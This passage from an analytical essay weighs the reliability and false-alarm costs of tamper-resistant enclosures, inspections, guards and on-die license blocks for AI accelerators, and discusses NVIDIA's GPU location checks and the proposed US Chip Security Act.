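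How useful the spares are depends on the network. In the NVL72, every accelerator connects to central switches, so a dead one doesn't interrupt the connections between the others. Google's TPUs form a grid in which data travels through neighboring chips, so a dead chip breaks the routes that pass through it. *Morphlux* (2025), which proposes a more flexible grid, says Google responds by moving the whole job to another rack. *InfiniteHBD* (2025), a competing network design, finds that Google's TPUv4 wastes many healthy chips when jobs use large groups, because the system allocates chips in cubes of 64.

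Some grids are even more fragile. *ACOS* (2026) proposes networks built from cheap optical switches, and reports that in its basic layout two failures in one rack would compromise the entire data center's network. A more resilient version uses a 72-node layout for racks with 64 active GPUs.

Even with central switches, the software must handle a missing accelerator. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, consider a training job on about 32,000 GPUs that splits each layer of the model across groups of 64. If 0.1% of the GPUs (32) fail, each failure can stop a whole group, so about 2,000 GPUs, or 6%, become unavailable. Keeping the job at full size would take about 2,500 spares, or 7.6%.

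Slow repairs make this much worse. If 6.25% of accelerators need repair each year and each repair takes five days, about 0.09% are out of service at any time, and 5% of groups of 64 have at least one out. If waiting for an inspector stretches each repair to 30 days, 0.5% of accelerators are out of service and 28% of groups are affected.

Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a damaged group continue with fewer GPUs, such as 62 instead of 64. In their simulations, training slowed by at most about 3%, even with very high failure rates. The slowdown fell below 1% when the remaining GPUs in the group ran at higher power, but the extra power and cooling this requires would be harder to provide inside a sealed enclosure.

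### What flexHEG requires

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that flexHEG could acceptably add 1 to 2% to the cost of a data center in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if it has high-level support. Applied to the price of a $35,000 accelerator alone, these limits are $350 to $700, $1,750 and $7,000. The eight spares in the sealed rack would raise spending on accelerators by 12.5%, before the cost of the enclosure. That would probably exceed the 5% limit, although the spares would replace some that the operator already keeps.

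The other requirements are qualitative. The enclosure should use little extra power, work with air and liquid cooling, and fit standard racks. False positives should be rare, and the accelerators should not become substantially less reliable. Petrie and Aarne would preserve reliability either by allowing regular maintenance or by designing the system to tolerate partial failures.

Nobody has publicly shown a prototype that meets these requirements. The 2024 report describes work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, with most of that money going to the AI processor. Its developers didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne still listed a tamper-evident enclosure as a future project that would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they said it was still necessary to investigate how often AI accelerators need maintenance.

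## Designs that make a false alarm cheaper

An engineer can make false alarms rarer by moving a sensor's threshold, but the sensor then misses more weak attacks. Four other designs leave the threshold alone and limit the damage that one mistaken reading can do:

| Design | What a false alarm costs | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that vote | Nothing, unless several sensors err together | Some detection, especially after an attacker silences a sensor |
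| Tamper evidence with inspection | A second look by an inspector | The ability to stop misuse at once |
| A guarded or jointly monitored building | A guard's walk to the rack | Protection against corrupt guards or a hostile host government |
| Off-switches embedded in the die | The wait for a new license | Simplicity, since thousands of extra circuits have to work |

### Letting sensors vote

Suppose three sensors monitor one enclosure. In any short window of time, each has a 90% chance of detecting an attack that is under way and a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. If p is the chance that one sensor goes off and the sensors err independently, then:

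chance that at least one goes off = 1 − (1 − p)³

chance that at least two go off = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The same formulas give both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

| Sensors that must agree | Attacks detected | False alarms per window | Attacks detected after one sensor is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 3 in a million | 99% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 3 in a trillion | 81% |
| All three | 72.9% | 1 in a million trillion | 0% |

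With one-second windows, the any-one rule gives about 95 false alarms per device each year. The any-two rule gives about one per device every 10,000 years, or nine a year across 100,000 devices. The any-two rule misses 2.7% more attacks but gives about a million times fewer false alarms.

A disturbance that affects all three sensors at once removes much of this benefit. Suppose one in a hundred of each sensor's false alarms comes from such a cause, such as a sag in the supply voltage. The any-two rule then gives a false alarm about once in 100 million windows, which is more than 3,000 times the rate in the table. A fleet of 100,000 devices would have about 32,000 false alarms a year instead of nine. The rate depends almost entirely on how often the sensors give false alarms together, which an engineer can't learn by testing each one alone.

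Sensors that measure different things are less likely to share a cause of error, but they may not detect the same attacks either. A drill that cuts a mesh can leave the voltage and temperature unchanged, so a majority vote among mesh, voltage and temperature sensors would reject the one correct alarm. The designer needs sensors that detect the same intrusion through different physical effects. Inserting a probe might change a mesh's resistance, its total capacitance and the radio response inside the case, although heat from the accelerator could also disturb all three.

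The designer also has to decide how the circuit treats a sensor that stops reporting. If the circuit ignores it, the any-two rule needs both remaining sensors to go off, and detection falls to 81%. If the circuit counts it as an alarm, only one more alarm is needed, so detection rises to 99%. But false alarms also rise, to 2 in a million per window, or about 63 a year, which would make the enclosure almost unusable until someone repaired the sensor.

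A compromise is to pause the chip when one sensor raises an alarm and erase its keys only when two do. Each sensor still needs a fairly low false alarm rate. At one false alarm per billion windows, each chip would pause about once in ten years. Someone who wanted to trigger the erasure would have to disturb two sensors, which might take no extra effort if both react to a failed cooling pump.

### Seals and inspectors

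If a technician accidentally scuffs a seal, the chip keeps working until an inspector has looked at it, because a seal can't shut anything down. Ansari, who rated off-switches as needing more research, argues in the same study that hardware for AI governance should aim for this kind of tamper evidence instead of absolute tamperproofing. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors can't physically stop a diversion, but they try to discover it early enough for other countries to react.

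The comparison works best for limits on computing power, because a cheater has to alter thousands of chips and an inspector needs to find only one altered chip.

Let s be the share of chips that someone has tampered with, d the chance that an inspector recognizes tampering on a chip he examines, and n the number of chips he picks at random. If n is a small part of the fleet:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

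For a random sample of 300 from a fleet of 100,000, this gives:

| Chips tampered with | Inspector always recognizes it | Inspector recognizes it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 26% | 14% |
| 10 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.15% |

The number of chips an inspector must sample depends heavily on the share that have been altered and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of exposing a scheme that affects 1% of chips, even in a fleet of a million. To have the same chance of finding ten altered chips among 100,000, a perfect inspector would have to examine about 26,000. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to check a limit on computing power, but it offers almost no protection to model weights, because a thief can take them from one machine.

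Ordinary wear would produce false positives. If handling damages the seals on one healthy chip in a thousand, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one damaged chip. The inspector would send that chip to a laboratory or look for others with similar damage. If the same damage made chips destroy themselves, the fleet would lose 100 accelerators, worth $3.5 million at the earlier illustrative price of $35,000 each.

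Inspectors can catch cheating sooner by spreading their visits out. If 1% of the fleet is altered and they examine 25 chips a month instead of 300 once a year, they have a 53% chance of finding at least one altered chip within three months and 78% within six. If the visits are unannounced, the owner also can't prepare for a known date.

Random sampling works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips. An owner could keep altered chips in an undeclared data center. Ansari notes that infrared imaging from a distance might reveal such a building by its heat. Power use is a weaker clue to what happens inside, because climate simulations and financial models also draw a lot of power, and Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting AI training this way.

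Inspection fails where inspectors can't get in. Smuggled chips may be in a country that refuses all visits, and a government that leaves a treaty can keep inspectors out. Inspection is also too slow for misuse that must be stopped at once, such as the theft of model weights.

### Guards who arrive in time

A guarded building replaces the inspector's occasional visit with people who are always nearby. The protection around the chip then only has to delay an intruder for long enough:

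time to break in > time to notice + time to respond

If an enclosure takes an hour to open, cameras reveal the intruder within five minutes, and a guard needs ten more to reach him, the defender has 45 minutes to spare. In an unguarded warehouse, the same enclosure would delay a thief by an hour.

Guards also make a sensitive alarm practical. In the earlier calculation, 100,000 accelerators with a threshold of 7 standard deviations produced about 11 false alarms a day. If a guard spends 20 minutes on each, the checks take less than four hours a day. If the accelerators instead destroyed themselves at every alarm, the operator would lose about 4,000 chips a year, or $140 million. But the guards may stop taking the alarms seriously, so the operator has to keep testing the guards.

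If a thief would need months to make stolen accelerators useful, as Cale assumes, the owner can respond even after the chips have left the building. This works against a thief who wants computing power, but stolen weights are useful as soon as the thief has other chips to run them on, so a guard has to stop him before he reads them.

Guards who work for the owner offer little reassurance to anyone who suspects the owner. Two companies or governments could instead monitor a building together, each with its own cameras and seals. They would face the same choice as the designer of a sensor vote. If either party can stop the work, one can disrupt the other's data center by inventing a breach. If both must agree, a party that is cheating can refuse. They could let either party demand a short pause and a joint search, but require both to agree to a longer shutdown.

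Even with cameras in place, the government that controls the surrounding territory can expel the other party's staff and keep the chips. The expulsion would be obvious, but whether that warning is enough depends on what the government could do next and how quickly. If the chips could be used to do serious harm within days, the hardware itself would need a way to stop working.

### Off-switches throughout the die

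Petrie proposes building that ability into the accelerator with the embedded security blocks described earlier, which stop working when their licenses run out. The chip turns off without receiving a signal, so this method also works on a stolen chip that its new owner has shielded and disconnected from the internet.

These blocks depend less on an enclosure because the main design contains no secret for a probe to find. The factory wires the authorizer's public key into each block, and that key can check signatures but not create them. An attacker therefore has to alter the blocks, and the features of advanced AI chips are too small for most common ion-beam tools to edit. Petrie's goal is to stop anyone, mainly a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization, so unlocking one chip in a laboratory would not defeat the system.

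Ansari compares the blocks with flexHEG's single guarantee processor inside an enclosure. The blocks are redundant, but they are exposed across the whole chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. The guarantee processor is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure. A designer could combine the two approaches, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the extra defenses for his blocks.

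Redundancy against attackers is not redundancy against faults. Petrie wants every important path through the chip to depend on several blocks, so a broken block can stop a legitimate owner just as an expired license would. If a chip has n blocks that must all work, and each fails at a small yearly rate f:

chance that the chip fails in a year ≈ n × f

With 1,000 blocks that each fail once in a million years, about 0.1% of chips would fail each year. With 10,000 blocks, the number Petrie uses to estimate how much die area they would take up, 1% would fail, or 1,000 accelerators a year in a fleet of 100,000. That would add about a sixth to the repair rate of 6.25 per 100 measured on the old V100 cluster. A technician couldn't replace a failed block because it is inside the die.

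Petrie gives no failure rate for the blocks and includes no spares. He acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects the methods that chip designers already use for other circuits to reduce the risk. That is plausible for manufacturing defects, which factory testing can find, but less so for faults that appear after years of heat.

One remedy would be to install the blocks in pairs and let an operation continue if either block permits it. With 1,000 pairs and the same failure rate, the chance that any pair loses both blocks within a year is about one in a billion. An attacker would still have to defeat 1,000 blocks, one in each pair, but the blocks would take up twice the area. A flaw in the shared design could also disable both blocks in every pair.

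Petrie would protect against design flaws by mixing several kinds of block. Some could use different cryptography, including methods that resist quantum computers, and others could compare long secrets without cryptography. An attacker who found a flaw in one kind would still have to defeat the rest. But the mixture can also make the chip less reliable, because if the chip needs permission from every block, a serious bug in any one design can stop it.

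The voltage and laser detectors that Petrie suggests adding to the blocks could cause more interruptions than broken circuits do. If any one of 10,000 detectors can stop the chip, and each gives one false alarm per million seconds, the chip would stop about every 100 seconds. Even if each detector gave a false alarm only once in 10,000 years, the chip would stop about once a year, and a job on 16,000 accelerators would stop about 44 times a day. Meta's Llama 3 run, on the same number of chips, had almost nine interruptions a day. Requiring a majority of detectors to agree would prevent most of these stops, but the chip could then miss a laser attack on one block, because the laser might disturb only that block's detector.

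After each stop, the owner has to exchange data with the authorizer to get a new license. Petrie estimates that each request sends out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and operators of data centers isolated from outside networks may worry that someone could hide stolen data in those numbers.

The blocks cannot be added to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms that measure computation, such as Petrie's blocks, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

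### What NVIDIA's location checks show

Current practice is closest to inspection. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

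NVIDIA's location-check service was largely optional until the company made it mandatory for non-US AI cloud providers, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Eleven days before that change, new US rules on renting out computing power took effect. An exporter now needs a license to ship advanced accelerators to any data center that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying the chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that NVIDIA's new policy is a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls.

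NVIDIA presents Fleet Intelligence as a defense against smuggling, and its announcement mentions no sensor or seal. An identity and location check would reveal some events much better than others:

| Event | Would the check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone moves a GPU to a barred country and leaves the software running | Yes, if the location measurement is sound |
| Someone unplugs a GPU and sells it | It would show a missing GPU, but a breakdown could look the same |
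| Someone opens a GPU's package and returns it to its rack | No, if the GPU still reports normally |
| Someone copies a GPU's identity key | Perhaps not, if the copy answers from the approved site |

Neither the check nor attestation can reveal a probe on the memory wiring. A neocloud could therefore pass every audit of identity and location while a technician reads a customer's model from an opened accelerator.

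NVIDIA will also keep visiting customer sites after shipment to confirm that its products are where they are permitted to be. These visits could supply some of the missing evidence if staff also examined the packages for damage, but that would mean removing the coolers, which takes much longer than counting GPUs in a rack.

NVIDIA describes the tool as a way to verify GPUs, not to disable them, so it avoids the main problem with tamper responses, which is that a false alarm can disable a working GPU. If a network fault makes a GPU disappear from the records, the operator has to explain it to an auditor, but the GPU can keep working.

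### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Chip Security Act, which would legally require location checks on exported AI chips, was close to passing but not yet law on December 9, 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had published the negotiated text of the annual defense bill the day before. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Congress had dropped a different chip measure from the same annual bill the previous year, after lobbying by NVIDIA.

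In June, the Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a detailed version of the Act for the House's defense bill. The negotiators may have changed its wording since. Under Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data center chips sent abroad, so that it can check whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could take several forms:

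- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a US-based or otherwise trusted company that it can account for every chip and keeps secure control of them, including during repairs
- signals between the chip and a trusted server that confirm its location
- another method that Commerce finds convincing

The measures in the company statements resemble the guarded building, because they rely on continuous control of the site and supervised repairs. None of the listed options requires a tamper sensor.

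Under Huizenga's version of the bill, Commerce could require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering or attempted tampering. The rule would have to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, so a company could investigate a false alarm before reporting it. The March version made such a reporting rule compulsory rather than optional.

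Commerce would also have to study ways to prevent tampering, publishing a first report within two years and annual updates for three more. The study would cover how feasible, reliable and effective each method is, what it costs, and whether it slows the chip or creates new vulnerabilities. It would also estimate what an attacker would have to spend to defeat each method on a large scale. Commerce could then require stronger mechanisms up to two years after the assessment.

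The version doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Most of the harsher tamper responses are therefore not a legal requirement for now, though the wording doesn't clearly forbid them. The requirements also don't apply to chips inside the United States, so they wouldn't protect the weights of a model in an American data center.

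Industry groups have questioned whether even location checks are practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in an interview that NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could implement the measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called them "potentially infeasible". Foster said NVIDIA never put its view in writing, but a tool that already covers 100,000 GPUs supports his account. The tool is evidence only about tracking and doesn't show that tamper sensors would be as easy to add.

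The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use a flaw in the proposed mechanism to disrupt or disable chips, including chips in the United States, where companies sell the same models. This objection is much stronger against a mechanism that can change how a chip works than against one that only reports its location, though a flaw in a reporting tool could still reveal where sensitive computers are.

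Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out a different problem with the inspections in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The March version calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. An owner who knew the date could remove the incriminating hardware before the auditors arrived. The sampling calculation has the same weakness, because its 95% chance of catching a scheme assumes that the altered chips are still in the building when the inspector picks his 300.
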